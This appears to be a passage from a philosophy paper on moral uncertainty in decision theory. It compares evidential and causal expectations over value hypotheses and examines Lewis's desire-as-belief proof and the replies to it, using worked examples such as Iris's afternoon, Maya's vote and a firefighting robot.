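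Podgorski mentions another way to account for the connection between facts and values: making the truth of a moral theory part of an act's outcome. He prefers his own repair because it also works for rules that don't average. The two methods agree for Heloise, since opening a box gives her no evidence about which theory is correct, but they disagree for Iris. If each outcome includes the correct theory, the outcome's probability given the act reflects any evidence the act gives about values, and the result is the uniform evidential treatment.

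The usual rule of holding values fixed suits a causal decision theorist, who holds fixed whatever an act can't influence and has no reason to make an exception for values. An evidential decision theorist needs a different justification, because she doesn't hold fixed the contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, even though nobody can influence those either.

A mixed treatment also faces the problem that MacAskill and Ord illustrate with Sophie's doubt about eating chicken. Suppose Iris can't tell whether her doubt about the forest concerns what trees experience or whether such experiences are valuable. A treatment that is evidential only for facts favours painting by 9 to 3 if her doubt is factual, but helping by 7 to 5 if it is evaluative. She would have to classify her doubt before deciding how to spend the afternoon, even though the stakes and the strength of the evidence are the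 same in both cases.

### Why evidential weighting needs comparable levels

Suppose Iris subtracts 10 from every value on v₁. Painting is now worth 0 and helping 2 on both v₁ and v₂. If the zero point of v₁ is only a convention, the new numbers represent v₁ as well as the old ones did. With values held fixed, the expected value of each act falls by 5, and helping is still better by 2. With evidential weighting, painting now scores 0 and helping 2, so the recommendation changes from painting to helping.

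Adding a constant c to every value v₁ assigns adds c × P(v₁ given a) to the score of each act a. In Iris's case, subtracting 10 lowers painting's score by 9 points and helping's by only 1. The recommendation changes once she subtracts more than 7.5.

So evidential weighting over values requires a common scale with comparable levels as well as comparable units. This is a serious drawback, because most methods for constructing a common scale supply only units. Variance normalisation, for example, makes it optional to subtract the mean value on each hypothesis. Subtracting the means makes no difference under the usual rule, but it changes what Iris should do under evidential weighting. Both of her hypotheses have a standard deviation of 1, so the method leaves their units alone. If she subtracts the means, painting is worth −1 and helping 1 on both hypotheses, and evidential weighting favours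 helping. If she doesn't, it favours painting by 9 to 3.

Riedener's theorem does give all the hypotheses a shared zero. But it assumes that the agent can rank prospects that differ in how likely each hypothesis is to be correct. Iris would have to judge whether v₁ being correct would be better than v₂ being correct. She couldn't settle that just by knowing how the stakes of her choice compare on the two hypotheses.

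She could avoid the problem by scoring each act, on each hypothesis, by how much good it adds compared with doing nothing. Painting then adds 0 and helping adds 2, whichever hypothesis is correct. But this method leaves out the good news that made painting attractive. An evidential decision theorist who compared the options in Newcomb's problem this way, one state of the opaque box at a time, would take both boxes.

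An evidential expectation over value hypotheses has no definite result if levels aren't comparable across them. This gives someone who accepts evidential expectations about facts one principled reason to hold values fixed.

### Two readings of "evidential for values only"

Now suppose Iris doesn't know whether the forest is still standing. Years ago, a guardian who knew the correct values protected the forest if it was valuable and otherwise let loggers fell it. Let k₁ be the hypothesis that it stands and k₂ the hypothesis that it is gone. Then the only possible pairs are k₁ with v₁ and k₂ with v₂, and each has credence 0.5. As before, painting has value 10 and helping has value 12 on the first pair, and the values are 0 and 2 on the second. Her credence in v₁ is still 0.9 given that she paints and 0.1 given that she helps.

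What should she do if her expectation is causal for facts and evidential for values? She could start with values:

P(v given a) × P(k given v)

Her credence in v₁ given that she paints is 0.9, and if v₁ is correct, the forest is certainly standing. So the first pair gets a weight of 0.9, and painting has the higher expected value, 9 compared with 3.

Alternatively, she could start with facts:

P(k) × P(v given a and k)

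Painting can't save the forest, so the probability that it stands remains 0.5. If it stands, v₁ is certainly correct, whatever she does. So the first pair gets a weight of 0.5, and helping has the higher expectation, 7 to 5.

Both formulas partly fit the description "causal for facts, evidential for values", but neither fits it fully. If Iris starts with values, she treats painting as evidence that the forest stands, which is incompatible with a causal expectation about facts. If she starts with facts, painting doesn't change the weight of v₁, so her expectation about values isn't evidential. She can't satisfy both parts of the description, because the forest would need a 0.5 chance of standing while v₁ had a 0.9 chance of being correct, and she is certain that the forest stands if and only if v₁ is correct.

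Multiplying P(k) by P(v given a) would produce those two totals, but it would give half the weight to pairs she has ruled out, such as a valuable forest that the guardian let loggers fell. This is the same mistake as in the formula that did not distinguish Heloise's two boxes.

Treating only facts evidentially creates a corresponding problem. Podgorski's formula gives the first pair a weight of 0.5, so helping scores higher, 7 to 5, but painting no longer counts as evidence that the forest stands. Hedden's formula gives half the weight to impossible pairs and favours painting by 4.5 to 2.5.

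In the guardian's case, facts and values are perfectly connected, but weaker connections cause the same trouble. Suppose that a fact and a value hypothesis each have credence 0.5, that painting raises both to 0.9, and that helping lowers both to 0.1. Even if they are independent given either act, they aren't independent overall. Her credence that both are true is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, but independence would require 0.25. If she starts with values, supposing that she paints raises the weight on the fact to about 0.76. If she starts with facts, it stays at 0.5. With two possible acts, this kind of ambiguity arises whenever an act is evidence about both a fact and a value hypothesis that are independent given each act.

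Robinson proposes classifying doubts by their source, which suggests a way to choose between the readings. Iris's doubt about whether the forest stands results from her doubt about values, so it would count as evaluative, and she should start with values. But the forest is already standing or gone, and a causal decision theorist will see no reason to treat painting as evidence about it just because the guardian acted for moral reasons.

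Starting with facts also makes the advice depend on how much detail the facts include. In the original case, Iris knows that the forest stands, and painting comes out ahead because it gives v₁ a weight of 0.9. Suppose the facts also include whether her moral sense is drawing her to the forest today. She has credence 0.5 that it is, and nothing she does now can change that. Suppose too that her act is evidence about values only because it reveals this fact, so that her credence in v₁ is 0.9 if she is drawn to the forest and 0.1 if she isn't, whatever she then does. The weight on v₁ becomes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for both acts, and helping comes out ahead. The advice has changed only because the description has. The uniform treatments give the same answer under either description.

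### Can an act be evidence about values?

These differences arise only if a person's own act can be evidence to her about which values are correct. Other people's acts seem able to provide such evidence, as Podgorski's example of the virtuous volunteer Ulrikke suggests. He argues more generally that we understand some beings as responsive to reasons, so what we expect them to do should depend on our beliefs about value. Someone with good evidence about her own moral judgment could think of herself the same way.

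It is harder to find a realistic case where such a person's act is evidence for a hypothesis on which another act would have been better. A reliable conscience normally leads people towards the best option. Iris's moral sense is unusual because it responds to the forest's value rather than the good she could do.

But evidential weighting can change a decision even without this feature. With values held fixed, Susan's best option is to split her drug between the human and the chimpanzee, which scores 73.5. Now suppose her conscience is usually right, so that her credence that chimpanzee welfare counts is 0.9 if she gives the chimpanzee everything, 0.1 if she gives the human everything, and 0.5 if she splits the drug. Evidential weighting then gives 0.9 × 100 = 90 for treating only the chimpanzee, which beats splitting the drug. It therefore recommends the gamble that seemed reckless, because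 taking it would be evidence that chimpanzee welfare counts.

Even this result depends on levels. If she subtracts 50 from every value on the hypothesis that chimpanzee welfare counts, splitting the drug then scores 48.5, and giving all of it to either patient scores 45.

**The tickle defence.** Evidential decision theorists have a standard reply to cases in which a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. If the gene works through a desire to smoke, a person can notice that desire, or "tickle", before she decides. Her credence that she has the gene should then already reflect the desire, so smoking would provide no further evidence that she has the gene. Most philosophers think evidential theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but Spencer and Wells note in *Why Take Both Boxes?* that Ellery Eells argued otherwise.

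The same reply applies to Iris. If she notices that she feels drawn to the forest, her credence in v₁ rises to 0.9 before she chooses, and it stays there whichever act she considers. Painting then scores 9, while helping scores 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 2 = 11. If she notices that she doesn't feel drawn to it, painting scores 1 and helping scores 3. Either way, she should help, and mending the fence is compatible with both confidence and doubt about the forest's value. Podgorski makes a similar point about Ulrikke, that anyone who knew her beliefs could predict where she would be without having a view on which cause was worthiest.

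The tickle defence doesn't require Iris to know herself perfectly. With her original numbers, evidential weighting favours painting only if her credence in v₁ is more than 0.2 higher given painting than given helping. But people sometimes discover what they care about only from what they end up doing. The defence also doesn't show that evidential weighting gives the right reason for helping, because it would still recommend painting if Iris knew herself a little less well.

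**Necessary moral truths.** An act can be evidence about a necessary truth even though it cannot change that truth. This answers another doubt, that if moral truths are necessary, they hold whatever anyone does, so no act could make them more or less likely. Suppose someone once memorised a thousand digits of π and now consciously remembers none of them. If she finds herself typing a 7 as the last of those digits, she has some evidence that it is a 7, although her typing could not have affected π.

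Necessity matters more for causal expectations. If the correct values could not have been different, they would have been the same whichever act the agent had performed. This supports holding them fixed in a causal expectation, so when we move Iris's probability from one act to the other, it should stay with the same value function. Necessity gives an evidential decision theorist no reason to hold the values fixed.

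### Objective value and evidential decision theory

Iris is unsure which values are correct, but she is certain that helping is the better act. Ahmed and Spencer (2019), in *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*, argue that certainty of this kind is a general problem for evidential decision theory. Their argument has this structure:

1. If options have objective values, an agent who is certain that one option has the highest objective value may always rationally choose it.
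2. If options have objective values and evidential decision theory is true, there are cases in which she may not rationally choose it.
3. So evidential decision theory is incompatible with options having objective values.

Newcomb's problem seems to establish the second premise immediately. Schwarz, in *One-boxing and objective consequentialism*, imagines a version in which the boxes contain units of moral value and the agent cares only about moral value. According to objective consequentialism, she ought to do whatever would in fact lead to the best outcome. She knows that taking both boxes would do this, because it yields 1,000 more units whatever the opaque box holds. Yet according to evidential decision theory, taking both would be irrational. Schwarz finds it unappealing that a morally perfect agent could be irrational for choosing what she knows she morally ought to choose, though he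 says this isn't a contradiction.

He also explains that causal and evidential decision theory can conflict only when the agent doesn't know what each option would bring about. In Newcomb's problem, she knows which option is better but not how good either one is.

An evidential decision theorist can object that Schwarz's argument assumes a causal account of objective value, on which an option's value is the value of what would happen if the agent chose it. *Objective Value is Always Newcombizable* considers three arguments that evidential decision theory is incompatible with options having objective values. Ahmed and Spencer reject a direct argument from Newcomb's problem and another from the idea that rational choice maximises an expectation of value. They accept the third argument, that objective value is "always Newcombizable", meaning that whatever objective values options have, there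 can be a decision with the structure of Newcomb's problem in which evidential theory forbids an option that the agent is certain is best.

Spencer and Wells give a definition that makes this easier to see. The actual value of an option is the value of the outcome that would result from choosing it. If every option has an actual value, both kinds of expected value are expectations of it:

- Causal: Σ x × P(the actual value of A is x)
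- Evidential: Σ x × P(the actual value of A is x, given A)

If an agent is certain that B has a higher actual value than A, then B also has a higher causal expectation, because the causal expectations of A and B use the same credences. Evidential expectations use different credences for each option, so their order can reverse. Iris's afternoon is an example that needs no predictor. Helping has an actual value of 12 or 2, and painting is always worth 2 less, at 10 or 0.

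In their paper, Ahmed and Spencer argue only that evidential decision theory is incompatible with the view that options have objective values. One of them is inclined to reject the theory, and the other is inclined to deny that options have objective values.

An evidential decision theorist could say that worlds are objectively good or bad but that an option the agent doesn't choose has no objective value of its own. Iris could then still be unsure how valuable the forest is. But she couldn't say that helping was objectively the better option, and many value hypotheses do make claims about options, such as that it would be wrong to break a promise.

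The first premise of the argument is hard to give up. In his discussion of Heloise, Podgorski defends a stronger version, on which someone who knows for certain what she objectively ought to do also ought to do it in light of her uncertainty. He makes an exception for disjunctive acts, such as "do A or B". He supports this version with several related principles, including that people should follow the advice they know a fully informed and reasonable version of themselves would give. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, describes a similar argument for taking both boxes. If an agent could see inside the opaque box, she would take both boxes whatever she saw, so she should defer to that better-informed self. Iris's better-informed self would know which values were correct, and would help the neighbour whichever they were.

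These principles also favour the uniform causal treatment over the usual rule's mixture. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows that she objectively ought to take both boxes, meaning that doing so would have the best outcome. Podgorski's formula, read evidentially, implies that she should take only one. Podgorski can avoid this conflict with his own principle by adopting a causal expectation for facts.

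The average value of the world is 9 when people like Iris paint and 3 when they help, because those who paint usually live in a world with a valuable forest. Most of the value they enjoy was there before they started painting. Spencer and Wells give a similar answer to the argument for taking one box, which is that people who do so end up richer on average. They point to differences in what they call environmental fortune. People who take one box usually choose in a room that holds more than a million dollars, and people who take both usually choose in a room that holds $1,000.

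Spencer and Wells don't rest their case on dominance, because they think certain self-undermining choices show that it can be rational to choose an option that is worse whatever holds outside the agent's influence. They hold instead that an agent should maximise actual value whenever it can guide her. It can guide her only if she can know that some particular option has the highest actual value, and could still know this on the supposition that she chooses it. Iris meets this condition. Supposing that she helps lowers her credence in v₁ to 0.1, but she still knows that helping is best.

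Kment offers the most direct challenge to holding fixed everything an agent can't influence. In a case he adapts from Ahmed, someone is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine whether she raises her arm. Let P be the proposition that they determine that she doesn't:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Don't raise arm | $1 | −$10 |

Raising her arm pays more in each column, and she can't influence P. But she is certain that P is true exactly if she doesn't raise her arm, so she is sure to lose $1 if she raises it and to win $1 if she doesn't. Kment concludes that she shouldn't raise it. On his account, an agent should use evidential decision theory on the assumption that facts she can't influence determine her act, and causal decision theory on the assumption that they don't. She should then average the results, with weights that depend on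 her beliefs about which assumption is true.

Kment's account mixes the two kinds of expectation, but only over facts. One might extend it to values. If Iris were certain that her conscience was infallible, so that she would paint if and only if v₁ was correct, two of the four entries in her table would be impossible. She would then compare 10 for painting with 2 for helping. This would be a reason to doubt that she should always choose what she is certain is best. The reason is weak when her conscience is merely reliable, and it doesn't support treating facts and values differently, since what matters on Kment's account is whether something determines the act.

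### Weights that express reliability

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, also allow the weight on a moral theory to vary with the act, but for a different reason. In their example, a small firefighting robot must choose between two rooms in a burning hospital. The left room contains insulin, which could save many people if a military blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot has too little time and computing power to predict the blockade reliably, so Szabo and Modgil reduce the weight on any evaluation that depends on such predictions.

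They start with weights of 0.6 on act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and 0.4 on a two-level theory, which follows rules where it has them and otherwise calculates consequences. They multiply each weight by a reliability score of 0.1 or 1, then rescale so that the weights for each room add up to 1. Only the two-level theory's evaluation of the right room gets a score of 1, because it follows from a simple rule about saving lives:

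| | Left room: weight | Left room: value | Right room: weight | Right room: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level theory | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Average | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot goes to the room on the right, although both theories rank the room on the left higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle, under which the overall ranking should place one act above another if every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that such violations are possible for a broad class of rules, including expected choiceworthiness, if the weights for each act can depend on the context in any way.

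The arithmetic is the same as in Iris's case. Each act has its own weights, and the right room scores well because most of its weight is on the theory with higher values. The result also depends on the absolute level of each theory's values. If we subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's values, the left room wins 1 to 0.

But the robot's weights mean something different from Iris's. Hers are her credences in each hypothesis given each act, so their average, weighted by how likely she is to perform each act, must equal her overall credence in that hypothesis. The robot's starting weight on act utilitarianism is 0.6, and its weights given each act are 0.6 for the left room and 0.13 for the right. These could average to 0.6 only if the robot were certain to enter the left room, so they can't be credences conditional on its acts. Szabo and Modgil start from the share of people who endorse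 a theory, and intend the weights to show how far one can rely on that theory's evaluation of an act in the circumstances.

It seems better to represent such unreliability in the values of the options than in the weights on the theories. If the robot can't predict the blockade, it is uncertain about the facts, and the value of the left room on each theory should reflect the chance that the blockade will end. Poor predictions about insulin are not evidence that act utilitarianism is false, and lowering its weight counts the uncertainty twice if the values in the table already include it.

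Szabo and Modgil defend the result by comparing it with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups reverses when one combines the groups. In their example, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted men at a higher rate overall, although four of its six largest departments admitted women at a higher rate. This happened mainly because women applied more often to departments with lower admission rates. Szabo and Modgil conclude that violating the weak Pareto principle isn't necessarily a fault.

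The comparison explains how the reversal happens, but it suggests the opposite conclusion about which figures to trust. The overall admission rates misrepresent how each department treated women, because they mix the departments' decisions with differences in where people applied. Similarly, Iris's evidential scores mix the good her act would do with differences in how valuable the forest is likely to be. Her act doesn't affect which value hypothesis is correct, so she should compare painting and helping within each hypothesis, and helping is better in both.

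## Whether desire can match belief about value

Suppose that, on every value hypothesis, each option is either good (choiceworthiness 1) or not good (choiceworthiness 0). An option's expected choiceworthiness then equals the agent's credence that it is good. In *Desire as Belief* (1988) and a 1996 sequel, David Lewis proved that, on some plausible assumptions, a rational agent's desires can't match her beliefs about value in this way. His proof seems to threaten any theory that bases choices on credences about value.

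Lewis's own target was a view about motivation. David Hume held that beliefs and desires are separate states, so that no belief requires a desire. Anti-Humeans disagree. On one version of their view, a rational person who believes that it would be good to help someone across the street must want to do so. Lewis expressed this version as an equation, which he called the desire-as-belief thesis:

V(A) = P(A°)

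Here A is any proposition, V(A) is how strongly a rational agent desires that A be true, and P is her credence. A°, pronounced "A halo", is the proposition that A is good. V must run from 0 to 1 because credences do. Lewis measured desire by an evidential expectation, in which w ranges over possible worlds and v(w) is the value of each:

V(A) = Σ P(w given A) × v(w)

Subjectivists as well as anti-Humeans can have an interest in the thesis. Bradley and Stefánsson point out in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* that "A is good" could mean that A would satisfy the agent's own desires. On that reading, many subjectivists would want rational people to desire things to the degree that they expect those things to satisfy their desires.

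### Lewis's proof

Lewis's proof also assumes invariance, which means that learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. This seems to follow from the formula for V, which averages over the worlds where A is true, using credences given A. If the agent updates by conditionalization, her new credence in anything is her old credence in it given what she has learned, so learning A doesn't change her credences given A. If the worlds also keep their values, V(A) stays the same.

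The argument runs:

1. By the thesis, V(A) = P(A°) before the agent learns A.
2. The thesis still applies after she learns A, when her credence in A° is P(A° given A). The desirability of A must then equal P(A° given A).
3. By invariance, the desirability of A is the same before and after.
4. So P(A° given A) = P(A°).

A and A° must therefore be independent for every rational agent. But even if they are independent for an agent at first, she can learn something that makes them dependent.

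For example, Maya has the casting vote on whether her town builds a bypass. She is as likely as not to vote for it and has no idea whether building it would be good:

| | Building would be good | Building wouldn't be good |
|---|---|---|
| Maya builds | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Maya doesn't build | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A colleague whose judgment she trusts completely tells her that she will either build the bypass or pass up something good. This is equivalent to "A or A°", so it rules out only the bottom right case. If he was equally likely to say it in each of the other three, her credence in each rises to 1/3. Her credence that building would be good is now 2/3, but her credence that it would be good given that she builds is still 1/2. By the thesis, the desirability of building is 2/3 now and will fall to 1/2 when she learns that she is going to build, which violates invariance.

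Other news can create a larger gap. If Maya had instead learned that A and A° weren't both true, her credence in A° would be 1/3 overall and 0 given that she builds. Hájek and Pettit note in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004) that the gap can be large in either direction, so the thesis still fails if it requires only that desire be close or proportional to belief. The proof doesn't cover agents who are already certain about A, about A° or about "A or A°", but a thesis that held only for them would be of little interest.

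Comparing options instead of scoring them may not avoid the problem. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Jeffrey Sanford Russell and John Hawthorne derive similar results from weaker assumptions and extend them to claims about comparative value.

### Desire as expected goodness

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replies that Lewis refuted an equation that neither Humeans nor anti-Humeans need accept. Broome thinks both should accept a different one, the desire-as-expectation thesis:

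V(A) = Σ i × P(Gᵢ given A)

Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree i. A rational person therefore desires A to the degree of goodness she expects the world to have if A is true. Humeans can add that people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is, and anti-Humeans can deny it.

Bradley and Stefánsson show that Broome's equation follows from Lewis's own formula for V. The worlds that are good to degree i each have value i, so together they contribute i times the agent's credence in Gᵢ given A. The equation can't conflict with evidential decision theory, because it only groups the terms differently. If a world in which Maya builds has value 1 when building is good and 0 when it isn't, building has an expected value of 1/2 before her colleague's remark, after it, and after she votes to build.

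Broome's thesis differs from Lewis's in allowing many degrees of goodness and in using credences given A. Huw Price had suggested making only the second change, so that V(A) = P(A° given A). According to Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Lewis didn't claim that his proof refuted Price's equation. He objected that the equation amounted to a stronger anti-Humean view, on which all rational agents desire the same objective good. He found that view comparatively unproblematic and didn't try to refute it.

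One might complain that Broome's thesis is about how good the world would be if A were true, not about whether A is good. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, thinks it natural to want more, such as an account of how believing it is good to give this money to charity can motivate someone. We might try to bridge the gap with a proposition, "A is good to degree i", and require that an agent's credence in it always equal P(Gᵢ given A). Broome resists this because Lewis also proved that, except in trivial cases, no fixed proposition has a probability that equals a given conditional probability whatever the agent learns. Expected goodness is therefore an average of credences in many propositions and needn't match the agent's credence in any single one.

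Nissan-Rozen proves in *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can all hold only in trivial cases. The thesis follows from the evidential formula whenever worlds have degrees of goodness, so an evidential decision theorist who believes in such degrees should give up one of the other conditions.

### The causal escape

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, argue that an anti-Humean can escape Lewis's proof by measuring desire causally:

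U(A) = Σ Pᴬ(w) × v(w)

Pᴬ is the agent's credence about what would be the case if A were true. Newcomb's problem shows that invariance fails for U. An agent who learns that she has taken both boxes becomes more confident that the opaque box is empty, which lowers the causal value of taking both.

Maya's vote can't affect whether building would be good. In a causal expectation, she therefore keeps her credence in A° fixed when she supposes that she builds:

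| | At first | After the remark | After she votes to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence that building is good | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Evidential value of building | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Causal value of building | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The causal value matches her credence at every stage, but the evidential value doesn't, because after the remark her own vote is evidence about whether building is good. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Graham Oddie makes the related diagnosis that Lewis's paradox is a version of Newcomb's problem.

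Byrne and Hájek mention two other replies an anti-Humean could give. One is that the proof applies only to hyper-idealised agents, and the other is that decision theory cannot express anti-Humeanism. The first reply concedes a lot, because the anti-Humean thesis is most plausible as an ideal of rationality.

#### Williams's reply

Williams argues that the proof can be reconstructed for most versions of causal decision theory. He considers an agent whose credences are given by Pᴬ, rather than one who has learned A. Supposing A a second time changes nothing, so A has the same causal value for this agent as for the original one. If the thesis applies to both, then Pᴬ(A°) = P(A°). This equation resembles the independence Lewis derived, but whether it leads to a contradiction depends on how we define Pᴬ.

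- **Chances:** Pᴬ(X) is the agent's expectation of the chance of X given A. If she knows all the chances, the chance of A° given A must equal the chance of A°. Conditionalizing the chances on "A or A°" destroys this equality, just as the colleague's remark did for Maya's credences.
- **Dependency hypotheses:** Pᴬ(X) = Σ P(K) × P(X given A and K). If the agent is certain of one dependency hypothesis, this reduces to P(X given A), and Lewis's original proof applies.

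The version of the proof that uses dependency hypotheses requires an agent who is certain of K but unsure whether A is good. Maya could be in that position if K specified all the facts but not the correct values. After the remark, the causal value of building would be 1/2 instead of 2/3, because her vote would count as evidence about values. This treats facts causally and values evidentially, but a causal decision theorist has reason to include the correct values in K, since no act can influence them. If K also specifies how the bypass would turn out, Maya can't be certain of K without being certain whether building is good, so the proof doesn't apply to her.

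Chance is a harder problem. Suppose Maya is sure which values are correct and knows that a bypass would have an even chance of turning out well. The causal value of building is then 1/2, so by the thesis her credence that building is good must also be 1/2. But if she never builds, it's unclear what she could be unsure about, unless there is a fact about how the bypass would have turned out.

Williams finds one formulation that assumes such facts and avoids the proof's contradiction. It uses Robert Stalnaker's theory of counterfactuals and defines Pᴬ by imaging, so that Pᴬ(X) is the agent's credence in "if A were true, X would be true". A° becomes "if A were true, things would be good". Supposing A does not change her credence in A°, because "if A were true, then if A were true, things would be good" is equivalent to A°. The equation Pᴬ(A°) = P(A°) therefore always holds.

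Williams rejects this formulation because it can give terrible advice. In his example, someone who plays the devil's game flips a fair coin many times. If every flip lands heads, hell results, and otherwise the player gets two Smarties. Anyone who doesn't play gets one Smartie. On theories of counterfactuals that Lewis and Williams have defended, it's true that if someone flipped a fair coin a billion times, it wouldn't land heads every time. So on the imaging formulation, hell gets no weight and the agent should play, even though she knows there is some chance of hell. Williams cites cases from John Hawthorne in which someone can be certain of a counterfactual even though the chance of its consequent, given its antecedent, is only 1/3.

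Williams thinks that replacing these theories of counterfactuals with a better one wouldn't help. If credences in counterfactuals always matched expected chances, the impossibility proof would apply again, and if they didn't, imaging would give bad advice in some other case. This is a serious problem for anyone who needs the credence in a single proposition, "A is good", to equal the value of A. Expected goodness avoids it. Bradley and Stefánsson give a causal version of Broome's thesis, U(A) = Σ i × Pᴬ(Gᵢ), and an agent can calculate its weights from chances without any fact about how an unbuilt bypass would have turned out.

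### Letting "good" vary with the agent

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but reverse the order of its quantifiers. Lewis assumed that a single proposition A° must match the desirability of A whatever the agent's credences and values are. Hájek and Pettit require only that, for each state of mind, some proposition matches A's desirability. The sentence "building is good" could then express a different proposition after Maya's credences change, much as "I am hungry" expresses different propositions when different people say it. Lewis's proof does not apply to this weaker requirement, because it keeps A° the same throughout.

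Lewis anticipated this and thought it too easy. The agent nearly always has the required credence in some proposition, but nothing makes it the proposition that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that established ethical theories do make "good" vary in this way. According to the subjectivism G. E. Moore described, someone who calls a thing good says that she approves of it. On James Dreier's view, she says that it accords with the relevant standards, which may be her own.

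These theories have trouble explaining disagreement. If Maya says the bypass is good, meaning that she approves of it, and her colleague says it isn't, meaning that he disapproves, both can be right. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference in attitudes as a sign that somebody has made a mistake, which gives them something to discuss.

Hájek and Pettit also apply the idea to "right". Many consequentialists think that the right option for an agent is the one that maximizes expected goodness by her own credences, so what "right" picks out depends on those credences. Hájek and Pettit argue that non-consequentialists must say something similar. This account suits the "ought" that is relative to an agent's beliefs, but it is less clear that it makes degrees of desire match degrees of belief. Maya may be certain that building has the highest expected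 goodness by her own credences, whether it is ahead by a little or by a lot, but her preference for it should be much stronger if it is ahead by a lot.

The loophole also fits evaluative uncertainty poorly. When Maya's colleague makes her more confident that building would be good, she should become more confident of the same claim she was unsure about before. Representing this requires value hypotheses whose content stays the same as her credences change.

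Campbell argues that the proof begs the question. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. Assuming the thesis is true, Campbell derives P(A°) = P(H given A), so credence in A° is a conditional credence. Conditionalizing on A then can't change it, so A° is always independent of A. Campbell concludes that Lewis was wrong to treat A and A° as separate regions of possibility that can overlap to any degree.

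But Lewis's other proof implies that no fixed proposition can behave as Campbell requires, except in trivial cases. Campbell answers that this would be a different argument against the thesis and that its soundness is controversial. Even so, Campbell's argument seems to move the problem instead of solving it. If "building is good" is an ordinary proposition, then Maya's table represents her credences correctly and the colleague's remark has the effect described.

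### Whether invariance is true

Bradley and Stefánsson attack invariance itself. In the version of decision theory that Lewis used, which is due to Richard Jeffrey, a tautology such as "B or not B" has a constant desirability, usually set at 0. Its truth is never news, so it is neither welcome nor unwelcome. Since one of B and not-B must be true, the average of their desirabilities, weighted by credence, must then also be 0:

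V(B) × P(B) + V(not B) × P(not B) = 0

Suppose a patient is waiting for a test result. Her credence that it will be clear is 0.25, and the desirabilities are 6 for a clear result and −2 for a bad one. If her credence in a clear result rises to 0.75 and the gap between the desirabilities stays at 8, they become 2 and −6. Once she is certain that the result is clear, its desirability is 0. This makes sense if desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. It also makes sense if desirability measures what someone would give up to make a proposition true, since nobody should give up anything for what she already has.

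On this account, the third step of Lewis's argument fails. Bradley and Stefánsson add that an earlier result against the thesis, from *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995) by Arló Costa, Collins and Levi, fails for the same reason. In *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, however, Stefánsson notes that Jeffrey himself and James Joyce accept a thesis that implies invariance. If the patient sets the zero of desirability at a fixed point instead of at what she currently expects, the clear result can keep its value when she learns of it. The ranking of options is the same with either zero.

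Giving up invariance in Jeffrey's way doesn't rescue the simple thesis if A° is a fixed proposition. Maya might learn both that she will build and whether building is good. Her credence in A° would then be 1 if building is good and 0 if it isn't. In both cases she would be certain that she will build, so building would have the desirability of a tautology, which can't be both 1 and 0.

Bradley and Stefánsson therefore also let the content of claims about goodness change as an agent learns. They need this for Broome's thesis too, because learning A doesn't change the agent's credence in a fixed Gᵢ given A, yet on Jeffrey's scale it moves the desirability of A to that of a tautology. On their account, levels of goodness are relative to the agent's present expectations, so a world can change level when she learns something. They argue that believers in objective value can accept this, since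 the ranking of worlds can stay fixed while the numbers move. An agent who measures goodness from a fixed zero can instead keep Broome's thesis, invariance and fixed levels together.

Bradley and List had earlier kept both the thesis and invariance by restricting what an agent can learn. Besides assuming that facts and values are independent, they allow updating only on purely factual propositions, which can never make a purely factual A and a purely evaluative A° dependent. The colleague's remark to Maya isn't an admissible update, because it is partly about facts and partly about values. More generally, they say, nobody should assert all three of the following claims:

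- The desire for A always equals the belief that A is desirable.
- Learning that A is true never changes the desire for it.
- A and the proposition that A is desirable are sometimes correlated.

Someone who accepts the restriction gives up the third claim. Bradley and List think that where there are correlations, it is unsurprising if learning that A is true changes how one values it. A defender of the thesis can therefore give up invariance in those cases, instead of the third claim. This seems better, since colleagues do make remarks like the one Maya heard.

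Williams also thinks the weakest part of Lewis's argument is its assumptions about learning. Even if people should learn by conditionalization, it doesn't follow that every proposition could be all that somebody learns. In particular, he doubts that anyone can always learn a pure fact without changing her views about what is good.

### Why two levels of goodness aren't enough

The simple thesis also has a problem that doesn't involve learning. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine sailing with two good friends, Ann and Bob, who fall overboard and will drown without help. They are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and just as certain about Bob. They also find saving both about twice as desirable as saving one. If their credence that saving Ann is good is 0.9, the thesis requires a credence of about 1.8 that saving both is good, but credences cannot exceed 1.

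"Twice as desirable" has a definite meaning here because the thesis fixes the zero of the scale at what is certainly bad. Someone who finds saving both friends twice as desirable as saving only Ann would be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither.

If the credence that saving Ann is good were 0.9 and the credence that saving both is good were 0.95, saving both would be only a little over 5% more desirable. A defender could accept this and deny that saving both is so much better, but people who had already rescued Ann would still risk a great deal to rescue Bob. The defender could instead lower the credence that saving Ann is good to below 0.5, which is absurd. With six friends in the water, the credence that saving a particular one is good could be no higher than 1/6.

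Measuring desire causally doesn't help. The consequences of saving both friends are about twice as valuable as those of saving one, so the causal thesis requires the same impossible credence. The causal thesis therefore avoids Lewis's proof but is false for another reason.

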